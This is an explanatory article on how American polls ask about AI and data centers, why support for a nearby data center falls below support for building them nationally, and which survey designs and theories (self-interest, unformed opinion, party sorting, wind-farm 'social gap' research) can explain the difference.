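# National and Local Questions in Polls About AI: Why the Answers Differ and Which Ones Predict Votes

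## How polls ask about AI in general and about AI infrastructure nearby

Opinion polls about artificial intelligence (AI) ask about several things, including the technology itself, the laws that might govern it and the buildings that run it. The answers differ because a person can expect good things of AI and still not want one of its buildings nearby. Pollsters have done most of this work in the United States, and the votes available to check it against are also American, so the findings may not apply elsewhere. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the survey research, found stark differences between countries, with people in China and India often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons.

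### Data centers

Data centers are buildings full of computers. They have long run the internet and cloud computing, and the largest new ones train and run AI models. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) reports more than 4,000 in the United States, with especially many in Virginia, Texas and California. Data centers use a lot of land, electricity and cooling water, and Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* traces residents' worries about the environment and their power bills to those demands.

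Most people encounter AI as software, which town councils don't vote on. A data center needs a site, a connection to the power grid and usually a permit, so it comes before officials whom the neighbors can lobby, sue or vote out. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) describes developers converting closed paper mills, smelters and glass factories, and residents who remain skeptical even in towns that badly need the money. Where residents have won, operators and landowners have often sued in response. By the summer of 2026, protesters had rallied in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

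Americans have only recently begun to form opinions about data centers. In January 2026, a quarter of adults told Pew that they had heard nothing about them, and another half had heard only a little. *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (CBS News, 2026) found that in June most still felt they did not know a lot about them. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that opinion worsened between January and September, though many people remained unsure. People who know little about a subject have little besides the wording of the question to guide their answers, so the wording deserves close reading.

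### One pair of questions

In the August 28–31, 2026 wave of the regular Economist/YouGov survey of American adult citizens, 51% said building new data centers was bad for the country and 20% said it was good. Nearly two-thirds opposed a new data center in their own community, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). That is more than ten points above the share who called construction bad for the country.

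Those ten-odd points aren't a clean measure of the effect of distance, because the two questions differ in more than place. The national question asks respondents to judge whether data centers are good or bad for the country, while the local one asks whether they would support or oppose a project. A person might think data centers neither help nor harm the country and still oppose a particular building.

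The answer options differ as well. In the wave of May 29–June 1, for which The Economist/YouGov (2026) published the full questionnaire, the national question offered "neither good nor bad" and the local question had no middle option. About three in ten respondents took no side on the national question (17% chose the middle, 14% did not know), against 16% on the local one. Some of the extra local opposition may therefore come from people who chose the neutral option on the national question and had none on the local one. Support was similar on both questions, with 22% saying data centers are good for the country and 24% saying they would support one in their community.

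The difference between national and local answers can look larger or smaller depending on the measure. Among the 1,604 people in that spring wave, the local gap, meaning support on the national question minus support on the local question, was about zero (minus 2 points). Net support, the share in favor minus the share opposed, was minus 26 on the national question and minus 36 on the local one, a difference of 10 points. Researchers dispute whether distance, wording, party signals or expected costs account for such differences, and a single pair of questions cannot settle the dispute.

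### The kinds of question

A national question concerns AI, its regulation or data centers in the country as a whole. A local question concerns a data center in the respondent's area, community or immediate neighborhood. Within that division pollsters use a handful of recurring types:

- General attitude to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked in the summer of 2026 what AI would do to the United States over the next ten years: 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one, and 35% an equal mixture. YouGov asked about pace, and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly.
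- Support for regulation. In the same Annenberg survey 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much.
- Building in the country as a whole. YouGov's good-or-bad question belongs here. Pew instead went through the effects one at a time, and got a more mixed picture: 39% thought data centers mostly bad for the environment and 4% mostly good, but on local jobs 25% thought them mostly good and 15% mostly bad. Other pollsters ask about a policy. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, in which 49% supported a moratorium on new construction and 16% opposed it.
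- Building nearby. Gallup and Annenberg ask about the respondent's "area", YouGov about "your community", and Milltown about a data center near the respondent's home. None of these phrases comes with a distance in miles, so a respondent has to decide whether "area" means the next street or the next county.
- Vote intention. UMass Lowell's *National Survey of U.S. Adults* (2026) asked which party's candidate people would vote for if the election for the House of Representatives were held that day. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* put Democrats ahead of Republicans on this measure by 53% to 42% among likely voters, in a survey that also covered data centers.

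Vote intention questions differ from the others because they ask about something people will do on a known date, and the official count later shows how far off the poll was. There is no such count of how many Americans think AI is advancing too quickly.

### Split samples and sampling error

The standard way to measure the effect of question wording is a split-sample experiment, also called a split-ballot experiment. As NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) describes it, researchers randomly divide the sample into two halves and show each half a different version of the question. Pew Research Center stresses in its guide to survey experiments that the version a person sees must not depend on their earlier answers or personal characteristics. Apart from the question, the two halves then differ only by chance, so a difference in their answers larger than chance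 would produce must come from the question.

Gallup asked both national and local questions about nuclear power long before anyone polled about AI data centers. Carroll (2006), in *Majority of Americans Support Use of Nuclear Energy*, reported the results from a national sample split into two halves. Of the 502 people asked about using nuclear energy to provide electricity for the country, 56% were in favor, compared with 42% of the 498 people asked about constructing a nuclear plant in their area. Because nobody answered both questions, the 14-point gap cannot come from people adjusting their second answer to be consistent with their first.

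The 14-point gap in Gallup's 2006 poll was about twice the margin of sampling error for the difference between the two halves of the sample, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the margin at the 95% level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With an even split, that is about 3 points for 1,000 people and a little over 4 for 500. Gallup gave ±5 points for each half. The margin on the difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which here is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points.

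Even here, the two versions differed in more than location. The national version asked about the *use* of nuclear energy, which an American could favor while thinking of plants already running, and the local version asked about *construction* of a new plant. Randomly splitting the sample shows that the wording changed the answers, but it doesn't show which words did so unless the versions differ in only one respect.

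Published margins are usually larger than the simple formula gives because pollsters weight their samples, which reduces precision. Weighting counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. The Economist/YouGov wave of 1,604 people has a stated margin of ±3.5 points, where the formula gives ±2.4, so it is about as precise as a simple random sample of 780. The margin is larger still for a change between two waves. If each wave has a margin of ±3.5, a change of less than about 5 points could be noise. Annenberg accordingly treated a fall from 42% to 39% in the share expecting harm from AI as no change.

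### Random samples and opt-in panels

This arithmetic assumes that the sample was chosen at random, which is roughly true of some polls. Gallup dials randomly generated landline and cellphone numbers. Pew runs a standing online panel but recruits its members at random. It started the panel by inviting people at the end of large random telephone surveys in 2014, 2015 and 2017, and 9,942 of the 19,718 people invited agreed to join (Pew Research Center, 2023). Random recruitment does not guarantee a perfect cross-section. Counting everyone who declined at some stage or later dropped out, the cumulative response rate for one 2023 survey was 3%, and weighting has to make up for whoever is missing.

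An opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, consists of volunteers who sign up to take surveys, usually for a reward. According to YouGov (2026), the firm selects respondents for the Economist poll from its panel so that together they represent adult citizens on characteristics such as gender, age, race, education and region. This works if volunteers think like non-volunteers with the same characteristics, but nobody can check that directly on a subject such as data centers. For this reason Change Research, which also polls online, calls its error figure a "modeled margin of error", a phrase it took from Pew.

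Opt-in panels also attract people who click through at random to collect the reward. Pew Research Center (2026) tested ways of identifying these respondents and found that removing them lowered error on most measures, though no method was reliable. One method backfired slightly because it kept only people whom researchers could match to voter records. The people it removed were mostly honest respondents, many of whom had declined to give a name or address.

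Opt-in polls can still be useful, and YouGov's pair of questions is informative partly because the firm asked the same people both questions. But a difference of a few points between a Gallup figure and a YouGov figure may reflect how the two firms find respondents rather than any difference in opinion about data centers.

### Archives and trends

The Roper Center at Cornell University keeps the largest collection of old polls, Roper iPoll. It holds nearly 800,000 questions and more than 23,000 datasets from 1935 to the present, according to William & Mary Libraries' *Roper iPoll*. Tufts University's *Roper iPoll* notes that the collection keeps complete question texts and concentrates on national surveys. This limits its use for studying local ballot measures, since polls of a single county are the least likely to be included. For AI, Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800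 questions from 218 studies, which ends in 2023, before Pew or Gallup had asked about data centers. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the field's main gaps.

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question each time. Pew Research Center, in its guide to writing questions, also advises placing the question at a similar point in the questionnaire, because earlier material can affect the answer. In December 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 10,181 adults whether new data centers had a "positive or negative effect" on the country. By late May 2026, the Economist/YouGov poll was asking only adult citizens, and the question was whether new data centers were "good or bad". Any difference between the two results would combine changes in opinion with the effects of different wording and a different group of respondents.

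Gallup's question on local nuclear plants is the best example of a long series close to this subject. It asks whether people favor or oppose "the construction of a nuclear energy plant in your area" as one way to provide electricity for the country. Gallup first asked it in 2001, and Gallup (2026) lists every reading since:

| Year | Favor | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34% | 63% | −29 |
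| 2004 | 37% | 59% | −22 |
| 2005 | 35% | 63% | −28 |
| 2006 | 42% | 55% | −13 |
| 2007 | 40% | 59% | −19 |
| 2026 | 45% | 53% | −8 |

Because the wording stayed the same, the rise in support from 34% to 45% is hard to attribute to the question, and it is too large to be sampling error. But the 7-point jump between 2005 and 2006 is about as large as sampling error could produce, since only 498 people answered in 2006. The series also has a 19-year gap, so it cannot show when or why opinion shifted.

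The context of the nuclear question also changed in March 2026, when Gallup put it next to a new question, with nearly the same wording, about an AI data center, which 71% opposed. Gallup (2026) rotated the order of the two, so some respondents had just given their opinion of a data center when they reached the question about the nuclear plant. Gallup's published totals do not show whether this made a nuclear plant look better by comparison.

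Even a flawless series of polls would record only people's answers. Dreksler and colleagues distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act, and warn that thinking does not translate directly into acting. The vast majority of questions in their database ask only what people think. Someone who strongly opposes a data center in her community may never see one proposed there. If one is proposed, she may skip the hearing and choose candidates for unrelated reasons. In 2026 some American communities voted directly on data centers, which makes it possible to ask whether answers to national or local questions help predict what people will do.

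## Four explanations of the gap

Researchers, pollsters and campaigners mostly explain the difference between national and local answers in one of four ways. People may want what data centers provide but refuse the burden, or they may use the local question to pass judgment on AI. They may have no settled opinion and form one on the spot, or they may take their position from their party's leaders. More than one explanation can apply to the same person, but they imply different predictions about what would change her answer, and polls can test those predictions.

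### Self-interest

The oldest explanation is self-interest. The benefits of a data center go mostly to AI companies and their users across the country, while the neighbors get the noise, the construction traffic and any strain on the water supply. A person can therefore sincerely approve of data centers and still not want one next door. This is usually called NIMBY, "not in my backyard". Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, an article on a survey by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes it as an unwillingness to bear local burdens for benefits that go elsewhere.

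A simple model shows how such a person can support data centers nationally but oppose one locally. Suppose she expects a benefit B if the country builds more data centers and a burden C if one is built near her home, and she thinks the chance of that is p. She supports building nationally if B > p × C, because she will probably escape the burden. She supports building locally only if B > C, because then the burden is certain. Whenever p is less than 1, the local condition is harder to meet.

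In this invented example, 100 people all estimate that living near a new site would burden them by $1,000 a year, and that their chance of living near one is one in ten. Each person's expected burden is therefore $100 a year. They differ only in the benefit they expect.

| People | Expected benefit per year | Build nationally? (needs more than $100) | Build nearby? (needs more than $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
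| 40 | $0 | Oppose | Oppose |
| 40 | $200 | Support | Oppose |
| 20 | $1,200 | Support | Support |

National support is 60% and local support is 20%, so the local gap is 40 points, made up entirely of the people who expect $200. If a developer offers neighbors $900 a year, those people come out ahead ($200 + $900 is more than $1,000), so local support rises to 60% and the gap closes. Any payment above $800 and up to $1,000 would have the same effect. Above $1,000, the people who expect no benefit would accept too.

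The gap also depends on p. If all 100 people came to believe they had a one in two chance of a site near them, the expected burden would be $500, and the people who expect $200 would oppose building nationally as well. National support would drop to 20% and the gap would disappear, although nobody had changed their mind about what data centers are worth. The near-zero local gap in the Economist/YouGov poll therefore does not rule out self-interest, because Americans may now expect data centers to be built anywhere. The model cannot produce local support above national support unless the neighbors get something extra, such as jobs or tax revenue, which works like a payment.

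A stricter version attributes the gap to free-riding. *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions* (Bell, Gray and Haggett, 2005) describes NIMBYism, properly understood, as a many-player prisoner's dilemma: everyone gains if the wind farms are built, but each person does best if they are built near someone else. One local site adds almost nothing to the collective benefit. If a benefit of $200 a year came from 4,000 data centers, each one would be worth five cents a year, and even the people who expect $1,200 would refuse to live beside it, so local support would be zero. Since some Americans do support a data center nearby, they must expect local benefits, see little burden, or think it wrong to leave the burden to others.

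A government that accepts this explanation can pay the neighbors or overrule them. The Netherlands tried overruling them with a so-called Nimby Bill, which let national and provincial authorities impose unpopular facilities on municipalities. According to Bell and colleagues, the only attempt to use it failed in 2000.

Pollsters should make the drawbacks and benefits explicit by giving the distance in miles and describing what the neighbors would receive, and should ask the same people how likely they think a data center near them is. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), for example, asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000.

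### A verdict on the AI industry

The same institute is also the main academic source of a rival account. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that Americans weigh the pros and cons of a particular landfill, warehouse or nuclear plant, but judge the whole AI industry when asked about a data center. Miquel Vila, lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, told Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, "What they oppose is AI." Vila thinks these opponents see stopping data centers as the way to stop AI development.

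An American who dislikes AI has little say over the software, but a permit hearing gives her some say over a data center. Most surveys come no closer to offering her that say than a question about a local data center, so she uses the question to object to AI. At the hearing she may talk about water or noise because officials can act on those objections, even if they are not her main reason. If her main reason is AI, her answer would be the same whether the site was one mile away or fifty.

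Holders of this view point out that few opponents know of a data center near their homes, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because few other Americans know of one either. Distrust of the builders is better evidence. Cole reports that respondents rated data center developers as more opportunistic than the builders of the other three facilities, including warehouses, which many people associate with Amazon.

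This explanation accounts more easily for the level of local opposition than for the gap. If people were answering both questions with their opinion of AI, the two answers should match. To explain the difference, we also have to assume that questions about AI in general bring to mind things people like, while questions about data centers do not. This is plausible. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), from the polling project Navigator Research, reports that a majority of Americans use AI at least once a day while viewing data centers unfavorably. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found one area out of 13, medical research, where more people expected AI to help than to harm.

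Two findings fit the explanation poorly. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose sharply while the share expecting harm from AI stayed about the same, so something other than opinion of AI must have increased the opposition. Cole's respondents expected data centers to benefit the country more than their own towns, which is the pattern self-interest would produce.

A pollster could test this explanation by keeping the building the same and varying its connection to AI. The pollster could ask one random group about "a data center", another about "an AI data center", and a third about a warehouse of the same size. Questions about AI companies would have to come afterwards, so that they don't bring the industry to mind before people give their opinion of the building.

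### Unformed opinion

Both accounts so far assume that people have an opinion and that the poll records it. Zaller and Feldman (1992) doubted this in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, pointing to two patterns in survey answers. When interviewers asked the same people the same question six months apart, only about half gave the same answer, and about 30% could have done so by chance. Small changes to a questionnaire could also produce large differences. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia.

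Political scientists had two explanations for such instability. Philip Converse thought that many people had no real opinion on many issues and picked an answer almost at random. Christopher Achen thought that people had stable opinions, which vague questions measured badly. Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people have several partial opinions that conflict. Their basic unit is the "consideration", a reason for favoring one side of an issue, and they assumed three things about it:

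- Ambivalence: on most issues, most people hold considerations on both sides.
- Response: people answer a question by averaging the considerations that are on their minds at that moment.
- Accessibility: which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but those a person has thought about recently are more likely to.

Interviewers in a 1987 study asked people what they were thinking as they answered questions on job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Between 36% and 48% showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. The figure was about 75% when interviewers had people talk through the question first. One respondent, a teacher, strongly favored more government spending in May, citing a crisis in education. In June the teacher wanted cuts, saying government was too big, and did not mention schools.

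Another invented example shows how this could produce a local gap. Suppose a woman has three reasons to favor data centers (jobs, tax revenue, American leadership in AI) and two to oppose them (power bills and water), and that only one, at random, comes to mind when a pollster calls. She will express support 60% of the time. She will give the same answer in two separate interviews only 52% of the time, even though she has not changed her mind. Now suppose that the words "in your area" make power bills and water each twice as likely to come to mind. The odds become three to four, and she expresses support 43% of the time. In a country of people like her, the local gap would be 17 points, even if no one were selfish.

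An opinion of this type is still open to influence, which has encouraged people on the industry's side. In February 2026, *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) described national opinion as "still up for grabs" and said the companies had a window to shape it. The Rainey Center, a policy organization that polls on data centers, read voters a statement about how the buildings recycle water and concluded that education was its most powerful tool. Zaller and Feldman would call this persuasion by framing. It brings one set of considerations to the front of voters' minds, so an opponent could undo it with a statement about power bills.

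Some respondents do contradict themselves in the expected way. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, found that 45% were "not sure" about a national ban and that about a tenth of respondents supported some kind of ban but also a data center in their own county. They attributed the contradiction to confusion. Under Zaller and Feldman's theory, these respondents could also have answered both questions sincerely because a ban and a particular project brought different things to mind.

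Polls can still be informative. Zaller and Feldman argue that the considerations are real even when the answers are unstable, and that a majority in a poll shows that most people lean that way on balance. The theory also allows for firm views, since someone who has thought a lot about an issue has many considerations at hand, which may all point the same way. The theory implied that getting people to think harder during the interview would make their answers more reliable, but in Zaller and Feldman's own data it did not.

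Pollsters should offer a "not sure" option, rotate the order of questions, and ask respondents in an open question what came to mind. If they test arguments, they should test those of both sides. Interviewing the same people again after a few months would show how much of the local gap was stable.

### Party sorting

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller argued that considerations come largely from political leaders. People who follow politics hear what leaders say and accept it more readily from their own side. When the leaders of both parties agree, attentive Democrats and Republicans move toward the same view. When the leaders disagree, the most attentive people on each side move furthest apart, while those who pay little attention hardly move.

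On this explanation, opinion about data centers looks confused only because the parties have not finished choosing sides. Voters already have signals to follow. The Spokesman-Review reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a nationwide moratorium. Tran (2026) described President Trump's deal with large technology companies, which is meant to protect consumers from rising electricity costs. Plautz and Marshall (2026) reported in *What do people know about data centers* that views swing when a question ties the projects to Trump. If the parties' positions harden, Republicans and Democrats should end up as far apart on data centers as they are on other energy questions.

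Party sorting would also produce a local gap, but one that differs by party. A question about building across the country brings Washington politicians to mind, while a question about a nearby site brings to mind a county board whose members may ignore the national party's line. Supporters of different parties should therefore disagree more on the national question. The gap should be largest among supporters of whichever party's leaders promote construction, because they follow those leaders on the national question and have less reason to on the local one.

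There are signs that leaders have so far followed the public. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, called the opposition "bottom up" in a New York Times article quoted in Alexander (2026), *American opposition to AI grows*. Parks (2026), in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*, reported that opposition had grown across the political spectrum since January, and Boudreau found that many Americans trust neither party on the issue. Zaller later acknowledged that his book had left out some attitudes that leaders find harder to shape, including those of "issue publics", groups of people who care intensely about one subject. Residents who fight a local data center resemble an issue public. But Zaller still thought that influence ran largely from the top down, and early agreement among voters doesn't rule out a later split.

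A pollster can test for sorting by naming a politician in the question for a random half of the sample, and by repeating the version without the name for several years to see whether the parties' supporters drift apart. Asking respondents where they think each party stands would also help, because someone who does not know her party's position cannot be following it.

### Wind farms and the NIMBY label

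The debate over why people support a technology but oppose its buildings is much older than AI data centers. Bell, Gray and Haggett asked why British developers had built only a quarter of the wind power capacity they had contracted for when about 80% of the public supported wind energy. They called this difference between polls and planning results the "social gap". An "individual gap" exists when one person favors wind power in general but actively opposes a particular wind farm. NIMBYism requires an individual gap, but the social gap can exist without one.

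One possible explanation is a "democratic deficit," in which a minority that opposes wind power controls the decisions. Planning procedures invite criticism more than support. Opponents also have more reason to take part, since they could save a view they love, while supporters know that one more wind farm will barely affect the climate. At Carno in Wales, a 1994 consultation drew 47 objectors and 40 supporters. A few months later, a random survey of people living only a few miles away found that 74% supported an existing wind farm and 23% opposed it. The example is imperfect, since the Carno wind farm was approved anyway and people often come to like wind farms once they are running, but it does show why the turnout at a hearing is a poor substitute for a poll.

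The other way is "qualified support". Many people favor wind farms on condition that they do not spoil a landscape, kill too many birds or make too much noise. When pollsters ask only whether people support wind energy, respondents cannot state these conditions, so they count as plain supporters until a project breaks one. They then look like hypocrites, although their principle has not changed. Bell and colleagues add that people often discover their conditions only when they face a real proposal. This is close to Zaller and Feldman's view that a question about a particular place brings to mind considerations that a general question does not.

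The Dutch researcher Maarten Wolsink, whose work Bell and colleagues draw on throughout, concluded that NIMBYism exists but matters very little. Bell, Gray and colleagues (2013) were more cautious in *Re-visiting the ‘Social Gap’*. They thought that true NIMBYs were probably rare, but that most studies could not have identified them. For example, someone who objects that a wind farm will lower house prices sounds self-interested, but she is a qualified supporter if she would object just as much on behalf of strangers in another county.

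The 2013 article also corrected the earlier estimate of the gap. Between 2004 and 2010, British authorities approved more than half of the onshore wind applications they decided, though the number of wind farms built was only 23.5% of the number of applications submitted.

By then researchers had identified two motives that the NIMBY label obscures. One is attachment to a place where people have lived or spent time, which Patrick Devine-Wright and others had studied. Bell and colleagues use "place-protector" for someone who opposes a project because of what that particular hill or valley means to them, and who may have no view about a similar hill elsewhere. The other motive is fairness. Wolsink and others found that people resent decisions made before anyone consulted them, and projects that profit the developer and the landowner while the neighbors live with the result. Residents who expect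 few jobs from a data center may be making this complaint, and a poll that records only opposition would not distinguish it from selfishness.

Pollsters need two more questions to tell these people apart. The first is whether they would accept an equally burdensome project in a similar place far away. The qualified supporter rejects it for the same reasons as the local one, the NIMBY accepts it, and the place-protector may accept it. The second is whether money would change their answer about the local project. It should persuade the NIMBY more easily than the place-protector.

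Responses to compensation are a less reliable sign of whether residents care about fairness, because a payment can satisfy both a selfish neighbor and one who wants a just share. Wolsink called compensation a dangerous strategy, since an offer made after residents begin to object can look like a bribe. A survey could keep the amount the same but vary whether the developer offers it before choosing a site or after protests start. A purely self-interested person should not care about the timing.

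### Predictions

The table shows what each of the four explanations predicts if it is the main cause of the gap. Qualified support has no column because it overlaps with two of them. Like unformed opinion, it makes answers depend on a project's details, and like self-interest, it means a better deal can change those answers.

| Evidence | Self-interest | Verdict on AI | Unformed opinion | Party sorting |
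|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Support rises with distance until the burden ends | Distance changes little | Support changes when the question draws attention to distance | Distance changes little within each party |
| Wording | Little effect, unless the words change the costs or benefits | Mentioning AI lowers support | Large effects, which shrink as people learn more | Little effect, unless the words suggest a party |
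| Type of facility | Support follows local costs and benefits | A data center does worse than an equally burdensome building with no link to AI | Answers follow whatever each building brings to mind, and vary most for unfamiliar ones | Each party's supporters follow its line on that facility |
| Party cues | Little effect | Little effect, unless the politician stands for the AI industry | Some effect, which another argument can undo | Partisans move apart and stay apart |
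| Payments | Large rise in support once the payment covers the remaining burden | Small rise, since money does not improve anyone's opinion of AI | Some rise, depending on how the question presents the money | Little effect |
| Votes | Opposition is strongest closest to the site | Opposition is similar near and far, and strongest where people distrust AI | Results drift away from early polls as campaigns raise new arguments | Results follow each party's usual share of the local vote |

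## Does distance change the answer?

If people oppose data centers because of the burden on the neighbors, support should rise as the site moves further away. Distance should hardly matter if they are instead judging the AI industry. Change Research tested this by asking American registered voters about three places, from the whole country to the plot next door, and asked again twice over the following year.

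Change Research's March 2025 questionnaire described data centers as specialized warehouses for computer equipment and did not mention AI. Voters then said whether they supported or opposed building them "across the United States", "in your local area" and "on a property near yours". Everyone rated all three places, which appeared in random order. They could answer "not sure" but had no neutral option.

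### Three places and three dates

The table gives the full series, in percent, from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Some of the April 2026 figures are ranges because random halves of that sample read different descriptions of a data center, only one of which mentioned AI.

| Survey | Across the United States | In your local area | On a property near yours |
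|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: support / oppose | 65 / 14 | 51 / 26 | 37 / 40 |
| March 2025: net support | +51 | +25 | −3 |
| December 2025: support / oppose | 45 / 42 | 36 / 52 | 23 / 64 |
| December 2025: net support | +3 | −16 | −41 |
| April 2026: support / oppose | 36 / 53 | 25–26 / 65 | 17–18 / 73–74 |
| April 2026: net support | −17 | −40 | −56 |

In every survey, support was lower for sites closer to home. In March 2025, 65% of voters supported building in the country, 51% in their local area and 37% on a neighboring property, leaving gaps of 14 and 28 points. In December the gaps were 9 and 22 points, and in April 2026 they were about 10 and 18. Since the same people rated all three places, at least 28% of voters in March 2025 must have supported building in the country without supporting it next door. Bell and colleagues would call this an individual gap, although some of these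 voters were unsure about the nearby site rather than against it.

These figures are clearly inconsistent with the idea that people answer every question about data centers with their opinion of AI.

Time mattered as much as distance, however. Between March 2025 and April 2026, voters' support for building data centers somewhere in the United States fell by 29 points, to 36%. That was about the same as their support for one next door in March 2025 (37%).

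Opposition to data centers grew more with time than with proximity. In April 2026, 53% opposed building them in the country, compared with the 40% who had opposed a neighboring site a year earlier. Over that year, the share who were unsure about building nationally fell from 21% to 11%, and the undecided seem to have moved mostly toward opposition. National net support fell 68 points, while in March 2025 net support had been 54 points lower for a site on the next property than for building in the country.

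### The same comparison in log-odds

Percentage points can mislead here because a share that is already low has little room to fall. In March 2025, support was 37% for a neighboring site and 65% nationally, so local support could fall by at most 37 points and national support by 65. Statisticians often avoid this problem by comparing log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of supporters to everyone else. Halving that ratio changes the log-odds by the same amount whether support starts at 60% or 10%.

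In March 2025, for example, national support of 65% gives odds of 65/35, or 1.86, and a logarithm of 0.62. Support of 37% for a neighboring site gives odds of 0.59 and a logarithm of −0.53. The difference is 1.15, so the odds of support were about 3.2 times as high nationally as for a neighboring site. The table shows the same calculation for the other dates, using the midpoint where Change Research gives a range.

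| Change | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| From the country to a nearby property, March 2025 | 28 | 1.15 |
| From the country to a nearby property, December 2025 | 22 | 1.01 |
| From the country to a nearby property, April 2026 | 18–19 | 0.98 |
| From March 2025 to April 2026, the country | 29 | 1.19 |
| From March 2025 to April 2026, the local area | 25–26 | 1.11 |
| From March 2025 to April 2026, a nearby property | 19–20 | 1.02 |

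Between April 2025 and April 2026, the effect of distance on support shrank by a third in percentage points but by only about 15% in log-odds. More than half of the apparent narrowing therefore comes from support being lower overall, which left less room for distance to reduce it. Distance mattered nearly as much as it had a year earlier.

Support also fell by similar amounts at all three distances, between 1.02 and 1.19 on the log-odds scale. Whatever turned voters against data centers that year reduced their support for one in another state almost as much as for one next door.

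Support for a neighboring data center fell by half, which limits what simple self-interest can explain. A self-interested voter who came to think that a data center was more likely to arrive in her town might turn against building nationally. But her answer about a neighboring site would stay the same, because that question already assumes that the data center is coming. Voters must have come to expect less benefit or more burden, or started to object for other reasons.

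One possibility is a burden that depends little on distance. In December 2025, 65% of voters told Change Research that they were "very concerned" about the effect of data centers' electricity use on energy prices. A person who thinks data centers raise everyone's power bills has a selfish reason to oppose one 500 miles away, and a further reason, such as noise, to oppose one next door. Fear of higher bills could therefore lower all three lines without changing the gaps between them.

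The party breakdown for December 2025 supports the same conclusion. Among Republican-leaning voters, 56% supported building data centers in the country and 47% supported building them locally. Among Democratic-leaning voters, the figures were 33% and 24%. Support for local construction was 9 points lower in both groups, although party sorting would predict a larger gap among Trump supporters because his administration was promoting construction.

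### Were the three surveys comparable?

The 29-point fall is far larger than sampling error. Change Research gives modeled margins of error of ±2.2 points for March 2025 and ±2.0 for April 2026, so the margin on the change is about ±3. The gap for the local area rose from 9 points in December to about 10 in April, a change well within sampling error.

The wording did change between the two polls. The March 2025 poll described data centers as facilities that organizations use to host websites, run cloud computing, process transactions and store data. In April 2026, half of the voters read that data centers "store information and process data", and the other half read that they power technologies such as AI. National support differed by only two points between the two April versions, so the mention of AI cannot account for most of the fall.

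The position of the question may also have mattered. In March 2025 it was number 64 in the questionnaire. Voters had just answered a series of questions about energy, including whether they would support a solar or wind project in their local area, and then one about what they had heard about local data centers. Someone who had just said they would support a solar farm may have been more receptive than someone who hadn't been asked those questions first. The size of this effect is unclear, but it could hardly have produced changes this large at all three distances.

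Change Research recruited its March 2025 sample through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and through text messages to people on the voter file. It adjusted the advertisements during the survey to reach groups that were responding too little, and weighted the results by age, gender, education, race, region, urbanicity and 2024 presidential vote. Its summary of the later surveys lists the same weights except for region and urbanicity. The omission may only be shorthand, but urbanicity could matter for a question about large buildings. The firm describes all the surveys as online polls of registered voters.

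Change Research partly attributes the shift to growing awareness, and here its comparison is weak. Most voters in early 2025 said that they had heard little or nothing about data centers in their *local community*. The firm sets this against a survey in August by Embold Research, its nonpartisan arm, in which about two-thirds had heard at least some news. According to Embold Research's *Internal Energy Poll* (2025), that question was about data centers being built in *the U.S.*

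At any given time, people hear more about data centers in the country than in their own community. *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (Global Strategy Group, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll that asked the same voters about both. Around 60% had heard some or a lot about data centers in the country, compared with 35% for their own community. Much of the rise in awareness Change Research describes could therefore come from switching between a local and a national question.

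### Other surveys over the same period

Opposition also rose in polls that kept their wording constant. The energy news outlet Heatmap asked four times in twelve months whether voters would support a data center near where they live. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026 and about 75% in August 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adult citizens about new data centers "in their area" and offered a neutral option. It reports that opposition rose from 49% in the spring of 2026 to 61% in the summer, while support fell from 21% to 14%.

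Embold Research carried out the latest Heatmap poll, so that series is not fully independent of Change Research. Annenberg used a separate firm, SSRS, and a nationally representative sample. The series also ran at different times. Change Research already found 64% opposed to a neighboring site in December 2025, two months before Heatmap found 51% opposed to one near the respondent's home. The phrase "on a property near yours" probably suggests a much closer building. Heatmap's 51% nearly matches the 52% who opposed a data center in their local area in the December Change Research survey.

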